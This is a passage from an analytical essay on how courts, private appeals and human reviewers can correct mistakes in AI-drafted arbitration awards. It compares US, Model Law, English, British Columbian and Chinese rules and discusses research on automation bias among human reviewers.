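These state rules matter more since *Badgerow v. Walters*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision about which court hears a challenge. Denise Badgerow lost an employment arbitration, believed that fraud had tainted it, and asked a Louisiana court to cancel the award. Her opponent moved the case to federal court because her original claims rested partly on federal law. The Supreme Court sent it back, ruling that a federal judge who is asked only to confirm or cancel an award may not look through that request to the dispute behind it. The request itself must meet the conditions for federal court, and the complaint about ChatGPT in *LaPaglia* did not.

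There is now an exception for people who sued first. In *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, the Court held unanimously that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration can still review the resulting award (Hillier, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Federal Arbitration Act Litigation Stays Provide Jurisdiction*). An employee with a discrimination claim might therefore gain by filing in federal court before arbitrating. The subcontractor's challenge would still go to a state court. State law might allow more grounds for challenge, but in most states the list is much like the FAA's.

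### The Model Law and England

Around ninety countries base their arbitration statutes at least partly on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) wrote in 1985. Article 33 lets a party ask the arbitrators, within 30 days of receiving the award, to correct computational, clerical or typographical errors. The arbitrators can also rule on a claim they overlooked.

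Article 34 of the Model Law lets courts set an award aside on a short list of grounds. The arbitration agreement may have been invalid, a party may have had no proper chance to present its case, the award may go beyond what the parties submitted, or the tribunal or procedure may have departed from their agreement. A court can also set an award aside if the law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if the award conflicts with public policy. The list again omits mistakes of law. Courts in Model Law countries generally read public policy narrowly, so a misread payment clause would not qualify.

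England never adopted the Model Law. Its Arbitration Act 1996 provides two routes to court that the parties cannot agree to exclude. Section 67 covers whether the tribunal had jurisdiction, and section 68 covers serious irregularities that cause substantial injustice. Section 69 also allows an appeal on a point of English law unless the parties agree to exclude it.

Unless the other side consents, the appellant needs a judge's permission to appeal. The question must substantially affect a party's rights, and the arbitrator must have been asked to decide it. The decision must also be obviously wrong, or the question must be of general public importance and the arbitrator's answer open to serious doubt. Finally, the judge must think it just for a court to step in even though the parties chose arbitration. An agreement to do without written reasons excludes the appeal, and so does adopting the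 standard rules of the International Chamber of Commerce or the London Court of International Arbitration, two of the busiest providers. Many parties have therefore given up the appeal without ever discussing it.

The Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended keeping section 69, and the Arbitration Act 2025, in force since 1 August 2025, left it almost unchanged. The new Act made a larger change to section 67. A party that argued about jurisdiction before the arbitrators and lost can no longer expect a court to rehear the issue in full with new evidence. The new Act also clarified that the 28-day limit for going to court starts when any correction request or private appeal ends.

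### Three versions of the payment dispute

Suppose first that the arbitrator rules for the subcontractor but makes an arithmetic error, finding that the contractor owes $11,500 and $6,500 on two invoices but ordering payment of $17,000. If the subcontractor misses the AAA's ten-day window for corrections, a court can still fix the total under section 11 or its state equivalent, because anyone who adds the two figures will see the mistake. Under the Model Law and in England, the subcontractor would ask the arbitrator to correct it instead.

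In another version, the arithmetic is correct, but the award dismisses the claim because the system interpreted the contract to mean that the debt was due only if the owner paid. A US court or a court applying the Model Law would let that award stand. An English judge could correct it, and the case would be easy because a 1996 statute makes such conditions ineffective in construction contracts unless the owner is insolvent.

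Finally, suppose the system makes the same misreading in 600 awards.

| | US court under the FAA | Court under the Model Law | English court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Corrects it | Leaves it to the arbitrator | Normally leaves it to the arbitrator |
| One misread clause | Lets it stand | Lets it stand | Can correct it, with permission, unless the parties excluded appeals |
| The same misreading in 600 awards | Lets all 600 stand | Lets all 600 stand | Can correct only the awards that someone appeals in time |

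No court in the table could correct all 600 mistakes. Under the FAA, only a party to the arbitration can ask a court to cancel an award, and a judge can't correct legally harmless mistakes just because there are 600 of them. When deciding whether an arbitrator was "evidently partial", judges usually look for a financial interest or a relationship with a party. A run of losses is weak evidence of either, though a lawyer might argue that a system which always rules against subcontractors is evidently partial.

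The subcontractors also face short deadlines for challenging awards. If the 600 awards were spread evenly over three years and someone noticed the pattern on the last day, only the 50 from the last three months could still be challenged in a US federal court. Under the English limit of 28 days, about 15 could be.

The pattern would also be difficult to notice. The AAA promises to keep cases confidential, and each subcontractor has only its own award. An award becomes a court record when someone files it with a request for confirmation, but winners do this mostly to collect money, and a contractor that has defeated a claim has nothing to collect. Almost none of the 600 dismissals would therefore appear in court records, while awards that order payment would be somewhat easier to find. Confidentiality also makes it unclear how many arbitrators use AI, according to Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer whom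 Bloomberg Government interviewed.

In a court system, a subcontractor would eventually appeal the error, the higher court would publish its reading of the clause, and every judge below would have to follow it. Arbitrators' awards generally don't bind later arbitrators. If a careful reviewer corrected the draft in the 200th case, the system could make the same mistake in the 201st unless the provider had arranged for it to learn from corrections. A US court reviewing the award would not state the right reading either, because the right reading is irrelevant to its review under *Oxford Health*.

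An English appeal could set a precedent. The courts hear section 69 appeals in public by default, and a ruling on the clause would bind lower English courts and guide arbitrators and AI providers. It would not reopen awards that nobody had appealed.

### Private appeals

Parties can pay a second set of arbitrators to review the merits of an award. *Hall Street* doesn't prevent this, because no judge takes part until the private appeal is over. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has offered such appeals since 2013 under its *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013). Its main US competitor, JAMS, also offers them, and JAMS's *Optional Appeal Procedures* (2025) calls it a myth that arbitration has no appeals. Both procedures exist partly because of a complaint by arbitration's critics that Bruner (2018) describes in a construction law journal, which is that courts can't help when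 arbitrators fail to enforce a contract's express terms.

| | AAA | JAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Material and prejudicial errors of law; clearly erroneous findings of fact | Whatever standard the local appeals court would apply to a trial court |
| Deadline to appeal | 30 days | 14 days after the award becomes final |
| Panel | Three arbitrators, or one if the parties agree | Three, or one if the parties agree |
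| Time | About three months in all | Decision within 30 days of the last brief, hearing or new evidence |
| Filing fee | $6,000 in a 2023 printing, plus the arbitrators' pay | A filing fee, amount not given in the procedures |

A misread clause is an error of law, so either procedure could correct it. Nothing in the AAA's appeal rules excludes awards drafted by its AI system, so two firms could apparently use both. Some details would still cause problems for a small firm. The AAA does not allow a party to raise a new issue on appeal, which would hurt a subcontractor that never argued how most courts read the clause. JAMS lets its appeal panel reopen the record for evidence that the panel's reading of the law makes necessary. In the payment dispute, this could be evidence about how long a contractor may reasonably wait for the owner's money.

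The cost is a bigger problem. Three arbitrators charging $500 an hour for ten hours each would cost $15,000, bringing an AAA appeal to $21,000 with the filing fee. A subcontractor that knew the award was wrong and had a 70% chance of reversal would expect to recover only $12,600. A single arbitrator would cut the cost to $11,000, leaving the subcontractor $1,600 before its own legal fees. The panel can shift these costs to the loser, which helps a party confident of winning. Still, at $21,000 an appeal is financially worthwhile only for claims above $30,000, and the AAA built its AI process for small disputes.

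Both sides must also agree to the appeal. The winner has no reason to agree after the award, so in practice the parties must decide before they know who will need it.

Consumers mostly can't use the American Arbitration Association (AAA) appeal procedure because it excludes standard-form consumer contracts. If a company writes its own appeal into such a contract, the AAA's *Policy on Appellate Arbitration Procedures in Consumer Arbitration Matters* requires the appeal to meet the AAA's fairness standards and follow its consumer fee rules. Under the AAA's *Policy on the Applicability of the Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules*, the company in a workplace dispute pays the fees of both sides and the appeal arbitrators. This removes the price barrier for employees but doesn't fix a one-sided clause.

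Private appeals do very little about the 600 awards. The AAA keeps the appeals confidential too, and the appeal panel replaces the award without sending the case back to the original arbitrator. A subcontractor could win its appeal, and nobody outside the AAA and the parties would learn that the system had misread the clause.

### The case for finality

The case for letting wrong awards stand is strong when mistakes are random. Suppose arbitrators decide 100 disputes of $18,000 each and get 10 wrong. If the losers challenged half of the awards in court, at $5,000 for each side, the parties would spend $500,000 to correct mistakes worth at most $180,000, and judges would get some cases wrong too. Firms that regularly go to arbitration have even less reason to appeal, because over the years they will win some cases they should have lost and lose some they should have won. A subcontractor waiting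 for money also benefits from a quick decision. Two firms could therefore sensibly agree in advance that neither would appeal.

The calculation depends on a decider who errs in one case at a time. When the same misreading recurs in 600 awards, $10.8 million stays with the wrong firms. If a court fight over the clause's meaning cost each side $50,000, the total would be about $167 per award. The mistakes also don't even out over the years, because the same side always loses, so a subcontractor with twenty such disputes would lose all of them.

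Defenders of finality can reasonably reply that human arbitrators share errors too, particularly if they come from one trade and took the same courses, and that nobody has proposed wider review for that reason. The saving also depends on one ruling correcting many awards, and an ordinary appeal corrects only one. In *Hall Street*, the Court relied first on the statute's words and said the consequences could not change them, so anyone persuaded by the figures would have to ask Congress to amend the statute.

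### Proposals for AI awards

Some lawyers would interpret the existing grounds broadly, treating a biased algorithm like a partial arbitrator and a processing failure like misconduct. Evans rejects this reading of the 1925 Act and wants Congress to add grounds for algorithmic malfunction, systematic bias and processing failures. New grounds would be much clearer than asking a judge whether software "refused" to hear evidence it had merely skipped. Evans also argues that the Constitution permits private adjudication partly because courts can review it, so review must be meaningful when the arbitrator is a machine. This argument proves less than it seems to, because courts have never reviewed the merits of human awards.

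It is unclear whether the payment-clause error would fall under any of the new grounds. The system didn't malfunction in the ordinary sense, and Evans's proposed bias testing concerns discrimination and unequal effects between groups. A court could treat a persistent tendency to rule against subcontractors as systematic bias, but it would be better for Congress to explicitly list repeated legal error as a ground.

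The main objection is that every losing party would allege a malfunction. Proving one could take experts, test runs and the provider's confidential records, which would cost too much for an $18,000 dispute. Providers would also complain, with some justification, that an AI award would be easier to overturn than a human award containing the same mistake, even if the AI system made fewer mistakes overall. One reply is to limit the new ground to errors that recur, so that providers would not face a lawsuit over every mistake.

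A cheaper reform would follow England and let courts hear an appeal on a point of law from an AI award when the point matters to many other cases. The judge would need only the contract and the award, not an inquiry into the software, and could publish the answer. Parties with lawyers could still opt out, as they can under section 69. Getting permission to appeal would be difficult because the subcontractor would have to show that its question affects many others, and only the provider has the other 599 awards.

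## Appeals from online tribunals and internet courts

Private arbitration providers keep their cases confidential, so outsiders can't count how many losing parties had good grounds for complaint or acted on them. Public online tribunals publish much more. The best known are British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and China's internet courts. Human tribunal members decide the cases in British Columbia and human judges decide them in China, so the records are evidence about online procedure, consent and appeals, but not about how accurate an AI adjudicator would be.

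### British Columbia's tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 with disputes about condominiums, which the province calls strata property. A year later it added small claims of up to C$5,000, and it has since taken on some car-accident claims, disputes in societies and cooperatives, and claims about intimate images shared without consent. The tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 8,806 new applications in the year to March 2025, including 5,737 small claims. The phone company's subscriber could bring a claim over an overcharge there, but the subcontractor's $18,000 bill is too large.

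People start with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that gives legal information and template letters based on their answers. They used it 35,146 times that year, and a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal says this suggests that many people solved their problem without filing a claim. Some surely did, but others may have decided that a claim wasn't worth the trouble, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

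Once someone files a claim, the other side must respond by a deadline. The two can negotiate on a private online platform, and if they don't settle, a case manager tries to help them agree. If they still disagree, a tribunal member decides, usually from written arguments and uploaded evidence, though the member can hold a video hearing. The winner can enforce the decision like a court order. The average dispute took 277 days to close, up from 208 the year before, which the tribunal blames on rising volumes and a tight budget.

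Few of the people in these cases chose the tribunal. As first passed, the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) had one section on the claimant's consent and another under which the other parties must either have consented or be required to take part. By the time the tribunal began hearing small claims, the government was describing it as "mandatory for most claims up to $5,000", according to the British Columbia Law Institute's *Changes coming to Civil Resolution Tribunal and Small Claims Court*. The Provincial Court of BC lists exceptions for disputes that are too complex for the tribunal or that may raise a constitutional question, and a judge can also take a case away from the tribunal in the interests of justice and fairness.

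### Cancelling a decision for a fee

Until 2022, consent mattered at the end of the small claims process because either side could cancel the tribunal's decision by paying a fee and filing a notice of objection, even if the decision contained no mistake. The parties could then have a Provincial Court judge try the dispute afresh. Harmer, in *Calling All Small Claims*, describes this as broader than an ordinary right of appeal and mentions that people who reran weak cases might face penalties.

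This arrangement would roughly have suited the tenant, except that her landlord could cancel the ruling too. In British Columbia, more than four in five final small claims decisions stood, although any loser could have cancelled them. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2022/2023 Annual Report* (2023) puts objections at 17% of these decisions before April 2020, then 14%, then 12%. The 17% is probably somewhat too high, because until 2019 people who had ignored the claim could also object, but the tribunal divided the number of objections by contested decisions only.

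The objection rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2019/2020 Annual Report* (2020), parties filed 132 objections in the year to March 2020. That was 15% of the decisions that members made after hearing both sides, but only 2.6% of all the small claims that closed. The tribunal reasonably cited the lower figure as evidence that it was freeing up the Provincial Court. But that figure is nearly useless for measuring how losers felt about their decisions, because the closed claims include settlements, which nobody objects to.

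The legislature abolished the notice of objection for decisions issued from 1 July 2022. The remaining route is judicial review by the province's Supreme Court, where a judge considers whether the decision was reasonable or correct and whether the process was fair. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is a judicial review?*, a court will generally step in only for serious errors or unfairness. The losing party has 60 days to file, must serve the papers on the tribunal by registered mail, and may have to pay costs if the challenge fails. If it succeeds, the court may just send the case back to the tribunal, which can reach the same result.

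| Year to March | Final small claims decisions | Notices of objection | Judicial reviews sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,026 | 147 | 5 |
| 2022 | 892 | 110 | 2 |
| 2023 | 883 | 54 | 12 |
| 2024 | 966 | none possible | 17 |
| 2025 | 1,081 | none possible | 18 |

Objections amounted to 12% of decisions in the last full year of the old route, while reviews amounted to 1.7% in the latest year. Challenging a decision had become much harder by then, but the people deciding and the kinds of claim were much the same, and nothing suggests that the tribunal had become seven times more accurate.

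The 6% objection rate in the middle row is too low. The tribunal counted 54 objections against all of that year's decisions, but parties could object only to those from before July, about a quarter of the total. If members issued decisions evenly, about 220 were open to objection and the rate was nearer 24%, or a little lower if some of the objections concerned decisions from late March. Despite the apparent steady decline, losing parties were using the route as much as ever when it closed.

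Strata disputes went through a milder version of the same change. Since October 2021, judges have generally had to accept the tribunal's findings in these cases unless the findings are "patently unreasonable" (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2021). Parties sought review of 4.2% of strata decisions in the two years before March 2022 (30 reviews) and 2.4% over the next three years (19 reviews), though these numbers are small.

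### What the judges corrected

The Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,598 final decisions across all its claim types in the year to March 2025, and parties filed 33 applications for judicial review, equal to about 2% of decisions. The tribunal doesn't publish how many succeeded, but it summarises selected court rulings. Its reports for 2022/23 and 2024/25 cover reviews of nine disputes, and judges overturned or sent back all or part of the decision in four of them. Four out of nine isn't a reversal rate, because the tribunal picks which rulings to summarise and would naturally pick those that changed a decision.

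The rulings do show what kind of mistake judicial review can correct. In one, a condominium owner had altered its unit, and the dispute was about whether the president of the owners' council had approved the work. The tribunal member decided the case on paper and ordered the owner to undo the alterations. The judge set the order aside because the tribunal must consider whether a case needs an oral hearing even when nobody asks for one, since parties are legally expected to appear without lawyers. The tribunal should also have asked the owner about its first response, in which it seemed to admit making all the alterations, although other evidence indicated that a previous owner had made some of them. A system that decides on documents alone could easily make this mistake, since it would have the apparent admission in writing.

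Judges don't always expect so much of the tribunal. In a dispute over a repaired ceiling, the tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert even though the homeowner had refused to let the contractor's expert into the house. The judge let the decision stand because the contractor had never asked for an order to inspect. The contractor lost partly because it didn't know what to request, like the subcontractor who doesn't argue the law on payment clauses.

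The most instructive case concerned an inflatable hot tub on a balcony. The building's bylaw allowed patio furniture, and the tribunal member held that the tub qualified. Earlier tribunal decisions had treated whether an object is readily moveable as a key test of whether it is furniture, and the first judge to review the decision approved of following them. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that this focus led away from the bylaw's ordinary meaning, and ruled against the hot tub. The appeal caught a questionable test used in several decisions, and members now have a published ruling against relying on it. But this required a building with the money and patience for two rounds in court, and it did not help those who had lost the earlier cases.

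### Decisions against people who never answered

In small claims, the Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,044 default and non-compliance decisions in the year to March 2025, almost as many as the 1,081 it made after hearing both sides. A later monthly count, for 2026, shows 148 defaults and 94 decisions made after hearing both sides. When a respondent doesn't answer, the tribunal generally assumes they are liable.

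Respondents who receive a default decision have a separate remedy. They can ask the Civil Resolution Tribunal to cancel it. In 2024/25 the tribunal ruled on 83 such requests and granted 73, generally because the respondent had never received the notice of the claim. Respondents have 28 days to ask, starting when they receive the decision or when the rules treat them as having received it (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *What if I don't agree with a default decision?*). Someone who never received the notice may well miss the decision too, so the 73 could be a small share of the people with the same complaint.

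The tribunal granted 38 of 121 such requests (31%) in 2019/20 and 88% in the latest year. More respondents may now have a good reason, or the tribunal may have become more willing to accept one. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

Of all disputes, 54% ended in a settlement or a withdrawal. The tribunal says that many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, and that people who reach one are usually more satisfied. But in the 2026 month, 228 small claims ended in withdrawal and only 27 in a recorded agreement. Some of those claimants had presumably settled privately or received their money. Others may have tired of waiting, as the average small claim took 250 days to close the year before.

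### China's internet courts

China opened specialised internet courts in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued rules giving them disputes that arise online, such as those over internet shopping, online loans, copyright, domain names and damage to reputation. In November 2025, new rules added disputes over data, personal information, virtual property and unfair competition online.

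Litigants file papers, exchange evidence and attend hearings through a website. Some hearings are asynchronous, with the judge and the parties logging in at different times. Under the online litigation rules of China's Supreme People's Court, in force since August 2021, the parties can record their parts of a trial separately only if the case is simple, they would have real difficulty attending together, everyone consents, and nobody disputes the main facts and evidence. A case like the condominium owner's would not qualify, because the dispute was entirely about who had approved what.

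The 2021 rules treat consent with more care than most arbitration clauses do. A court needs a party's consent to litigate online, and choosing to file online counts as consent. If only one side agrees, that side can attend by video while the other comes to the courtroom. A court may not presume that a party who consented to one stage, such as exchanging evidence, has consented to the others. A party that changes its mind can ask within a reasonable time to return to the courtroom, and the court can allow this unless it thinks the request is a delaying tactic. The AI Arbitrator's five agreements in one would not meet requirements like these. Under the 2021 rules, though, parties consent only to litigating online, since a defendant can't refuse to be sued.

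In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge bears the responsibility. Users may decide whether to accept an AI tool's help and may stop using it at any time. That plainly protects a litigant using a court chatbot. It is less clear whether it lets her object to a tool the judge uses, and she might never learn that the judge had used one. California's new rule for arbitrators resembles the opinion's provisions on the judge's role, and the AAA's process would fit badly with them.

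Parties who lose in China's internet courts can appeal to an intermediate court in the same city. In Beijing and Guangzhou, appeals about online copyright or domain names go to a specialised court instead. The appeal court can reconsider both the facts and the law, unlike a Canadian judge on judicial review. But judgments under the small-claims procedure are final.

A white paper from the Supreme People's Court reported that the three internet courts had closed 88,401 cases by the end of October 2019, and that parties had accepted the first-instance result in 98% of them. Chinese courts usually calculate this rate by dividing the number of cases nobody appealed by the number closed. Settlements, withdrawals and small-claims judgments that the loser had no right to appeal therefore count as acceptance. If half the cases had ended without a judgment, for example, the appeal rate would be 4%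 among all judgments and higher among those that could be appealed. The new kinds of case may also lower the acceptance rate. People are more likely to contest a ruling on who owns a dataset than one on a late parcel, so more appeals after 2025 would be poor evidence that the judges had got worse.

### What a rate of 2% can hide

The first half of the formula for corrections, with the challenges from parties who deserved to lose added in, gives the rate at which decisions attract challenges:

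challenge rate = error rate × share of wronged parties who challenge + (1 − error rate) × share of other losers who challenge

An annual report gives the review rate, but not the error rate or how often wronged parties seek review. Two hypothetical tribunals could each have produced British Columbia's 18 reviews from 1,081 small claims decisions. One is wrong in 2% of cases, and review is sought by half of the people it wrongs and 0.7% of other losing parties. The other is wrong in 20% of cases, and review is sought by 5% of the people it wrongs and 0.85% of other losing parties.

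| | Careful tribunal | Careless tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 22 | 216 |
| Wrong decisions challenged | 11 | 11 |
| Correct decisions challenged | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody challenges | 11 | 205 |

Both tribunals have 18 challenges, so both report a challenge rate of 1.7%. In each, 11 of the 18 challenges are justified, so judges who got every case right would overturn 11 decisions. The tribunals differ in how many wronged people never challenge their decisions, which court statistics don't record. A reader who had both the challenge rate and the reversal rate still couldn't tell them apart.

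### Telling the explanations apart

Correct decisions would produce a low appeal rate, but so would several more worrying causes. Most of these causes would produce different patterns in data that a tribunal could collect.

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Most decisions are right | Have someone independent decide a random sample of unchallenged cases again |
| The sums are too small | Compare challenge rates by the amount each loser lost |
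| Challenging costs too much | Compare rates before and after a change in the fee or the route |
| Losers don't know they can | Send half of them a plain explanation and compare the two halves |
| Many losers never took part | Count defaults separately, and check whether the notices arrived |
| One side is in court all the time | Count challenges by one-time and regular litigants, and see who settles |

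Only sampling can test the first explanation directly, and it belongs with the audit methods. British Columbia's figures already provide partial evidence on some of the others.

The evidence is strongest on cost, because of what happened when the notice of objection ended. If the subscriber wrongly loses C$3,000 and has an even chance of getting it back through the courts, the challenge is worth C$1,500 to her. TRAC's *I Disagree with my Decision*, written for tenants, gives C$200 as the fee for judicial review in the same court, so she should go ahead if she can manage the paperwork herself. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at C$400 an hour would cost C$4,000, more than the whole claim. The judge will also be looking for serious errors, whereas under the old route she only had to be dissatisfied.

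That also makes the old, higher rate hard to interpret. A debtor who only wanted more time could cancel a sound decision and make the creditor start again in the Provincial Court. Outcomes in that court would have been useful because a judge decided the same dispute afresh, but objections alone couldn't show whether a party had been wronged or just wanted to delay payment.

Challenge rates also rise with the money involved. In 2024/25 they were 1.7% for small claims, 2.7% for strata disputes, which have no monetary limit, and 10% for motor vehicle injuries, where claims can reach C$50,000. The injury figure comes from 7 reviews and 67 decisions, and injured people may be more likely to have lawyers, so it suggests but doesn't prove that larger sums lead to more challenges. Some people continue regardless of the amount. Cheryl Stein lost a claim about repairs to her convertible, failed on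 judicial review and went on to the Court of Appeal, according to Dickson, a judge of that court.

Ignorance is harder to study because the people concerned are hard to reach. The tribunal surveys its users, and in 2024/25 80% of those who replied felt it had treated them fairly. But only 4% of those invited completed the survey. Of those who did, 71% were applicants, and about the same proportion had a university or college degree. The sample leaves out parties who ignored the claim against them. The 1.7% challenge rate also leaves default decisions out of its divisor, though it counts requests to review them as challenges. The Dutch e-Court's silent debtors would have given it a low appeal rate too, which would have looked like a good result.

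### When one side is always there

A company that appears in hundreds of cases can afford to appeal a C$400 ruling because the result could affect what it pays in later cases, but its customer can't. The company can also settle with customers whose cases might set a precedent against it. Even if the overall appeal rate is low, most appeals could then be the company's own, and judges would seldom hear about mistakes in its favour.

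Accident claims are a place to look for this, since the other party is always ICBC, the province's public car insurer. By March 2025 the tribunal had made 122 final decisions about accident benefits or responsibility for a crash, and nobody had sought judicial review of any of them. At the 2% rate for all decisions, two or three challenges would be expected, but there would be none about one time in twelve by chance, so the gap is suggestive at most. It may partly reflect how new these claims are. By 2026 at least one claimant had gone to court. Canadian Lawyer's *Yates v British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal), 2026 BCSC 768* (2026) describes a man without a lawyer who accused the tribunal of bias, partly because it had let ICBC file material after a deadline. Counting wins and court challenges separately for ICBC and its customers would be more informative than any single case.

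Regular litigants don't always use their advantage, however. For years the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded passengers compensation for delayed and cancelled flights, treating their claims as ordinary claims for damages. If that was wrong, the tribunal had no authority over any of these claims. Yet it observed in a later decision that no airline had ever challenged its authority on that basis, though airlines had the most cases and presumably the best lawyers.

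The question of whether the Civil Resolution Tribunal could decide flight claims reached a judge through a case that Air Passenger Rights, a non-profit group, had brought against WestJet. In October 2025 British Columbia's Supreme Court held that these claims belonged to a federal agency instead. The tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT’s Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2026, so the tribunal had been right to hear them. But for several years nobody could have known that from the lack of challenges, since every flight case involved a point of law on which two courts later disagreed.

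The same judgment may change who brings these challenges. *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines* (Singh, 2026) reports that passengers may now assign their claims to third parties. A passenger who wrongly loses C$400 will rarely go to the Supreme Court. A business that has bought a thousand such claims could win or lose C$400,000 depending on how the tribunal interprets one rule, and it would see all thousand results.

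## What human review adds

An appeal helps only a losing party who brings one. A human arbitrator who reads every AI-drafted decision before the parties receive it could catch mistakes that the loser never suspects, which is the best argument for this kind of review. How well it works depends largely on whether the arbitrator sees the AI's answer before forming a view.

### Approving, reconsidering and deciding afresh

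When an arbitrator must approve an AI system's draft, they read it before it becomes an award, then sign, edit or reject it. This review covers every case, including those of people who would never complain. It is better at catching obvious mistakes, such as an invented citation or a sum that doesn't add up, than a well-written misreading of a contract.

In reconsideration, a person reviews the case again at a party's request. This reviewer has the losing party's account of what went wrong, which the approving arbitrator lacked. If the system overlooked a delivery receipt, the party who uploaded it can point to it. But a party has to suspect a mistake before it asks, so reconsideration has the same weakness as an appeal.

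A reviewer who decides a case afresh works from the file without seeing the AI's answer, so a persuasive draft can't mislead them. They can still misread the clause, and they cost as much as an ordinary arbitrator.

An invented example illustrates the differences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, 60 of them because of the payment clause. If approving arbitrators notice the clause error 30% of the time, they correct 18 of the 60. If 5% of the wronged subcontractors ask for reconsideration and the reviewer corrects 70% of those awards, about two are corrected. If someone deciding afresh reads the clause correctly 80% of the time, they get 48 of the 60 right.

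That last figure overstates how well the human does. Suppose the same person gets 10% of the other 940 cases wrong, where the machine gets 40 wrong. They would make 94 mistakes there and 12 over the clause, or 106 in all, slightly more than the machine. The gain comes from comparing the two answers. If their mistakes in the other 940 cases are unrelated, the person and the machine disagree in 174 of the 1,000 cases and are both wrong in 16. A third reader who settles the 174 disagreements with 90% accuracy gets about 17 wrong, which leaves 33 wrong awards instead of 100. But this requires 1,000 ordinary human decisions, which would wipe out the savings that attracted the parties to an AI system.

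### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known critique of human review. Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on a person to oversee an algorithm and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then to submit its plans to public review. Much of the research behind this critique concerned risk scores, which give an official a number and few reasons. A language model writes out its reasons, which gives a reviewer more to check but can also persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong decision.

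Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. People miss problems that the system didn't flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in experts as well as novices. The review also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. This is discouraging for the American Arbitration Association (AAA), since special training for reviewers is one of its main safeguards.

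Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested it on 167 US federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and said what damages they would award. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000. A figure from an obviously weak argument moved experienced judges, so a figure in a careful draft award would presumably move them too.

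*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a newer experiment, which used a language model. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and all could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy and the others scored 85%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial is small, but the doctors' training and their freedom to ignore the advice did not prevent the gap. The errors also appeared in half of the cases, and an arbitrator who sees them in only one case in ten has less reason to stay alert.

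The effort of correcting a mistake also affects how well people review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. An arbitrator reviewing a draft is in that position, because they can approve it with a signature but may have to rewrite the reasons if they disagree. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

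Results from legal work are somewhat more encouraging. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had 127 law students do realistic legal tasks with and without AI help. Both AI tools made the students faster and generally improved their work. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, left some invented material in their answers. Those who used a legal tool that looked up its sources left about as much invented material as students working without AI. The AAA's system looks up sources in a similar way, which helps with invented material, the easiest mistake to notice, but does little to prevent a draft from misapplying a real case.

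### The arbitrator who signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says an experienced arbitrator validates every AI output "for logic, fairness, and legal soundness", which is a high standard. A reviewer who met it would catch the payment-clause error, since a decision based on a misread contract is not legally sound. The AAA's description of the process doesn't include how long arbitrators spend on a case or how often they change the draft.

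The fee sets a rough limit on how long the arbitrator can spend on a case. Even if the claimant's whole $2,500 went to an arbitrator charging $500 an hour, it would buy only five hours. The makers of Arbitrus estimated that a human arbitrator needs 21 hours for a small case, though their figure presumably covers some messier disputes. Five hours is plenty to read a short contract and a dozen invoices. But an arbitrator could also sign a fluent draft in twenty minutes, and the parties would see the same award either way.

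The AAA's construction arbitrators would have a good chance of noticing the error, because the difference between a clause that delays payment and one that excuses it is a standard topic in their field. But the draft could cite real decisions about the other kind of clause, so checking only that the cases exist would not reveal the error. The risk of missing it is probably greater in the commercial disputes that the AAA now accepts, since few arbitrators know the standard clauses of every trade.

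Reviewers would also differ. If 12 of the 17 arbitrators whom the AAA names on its site always noticed the error and the other five never did, randomly assigning the 60 cases would let about 18 wrong awards through. That would be unfair to those subcontractors, but the conflicting results would leave a sign of the error, which would be missing if a system were wrong every time.

An override rate would be most useful if the AAA broke it down by issue. In this example, arbitrators reverse the draft in 42 of the 60 payment-clause cases. If they also reverse eight of the other 940 cases, the overall rate is 5%, which looks like ordinary supervision. But the rate for payment-clause cases is 70%, which is a strong reason to stop the system from deciding them.

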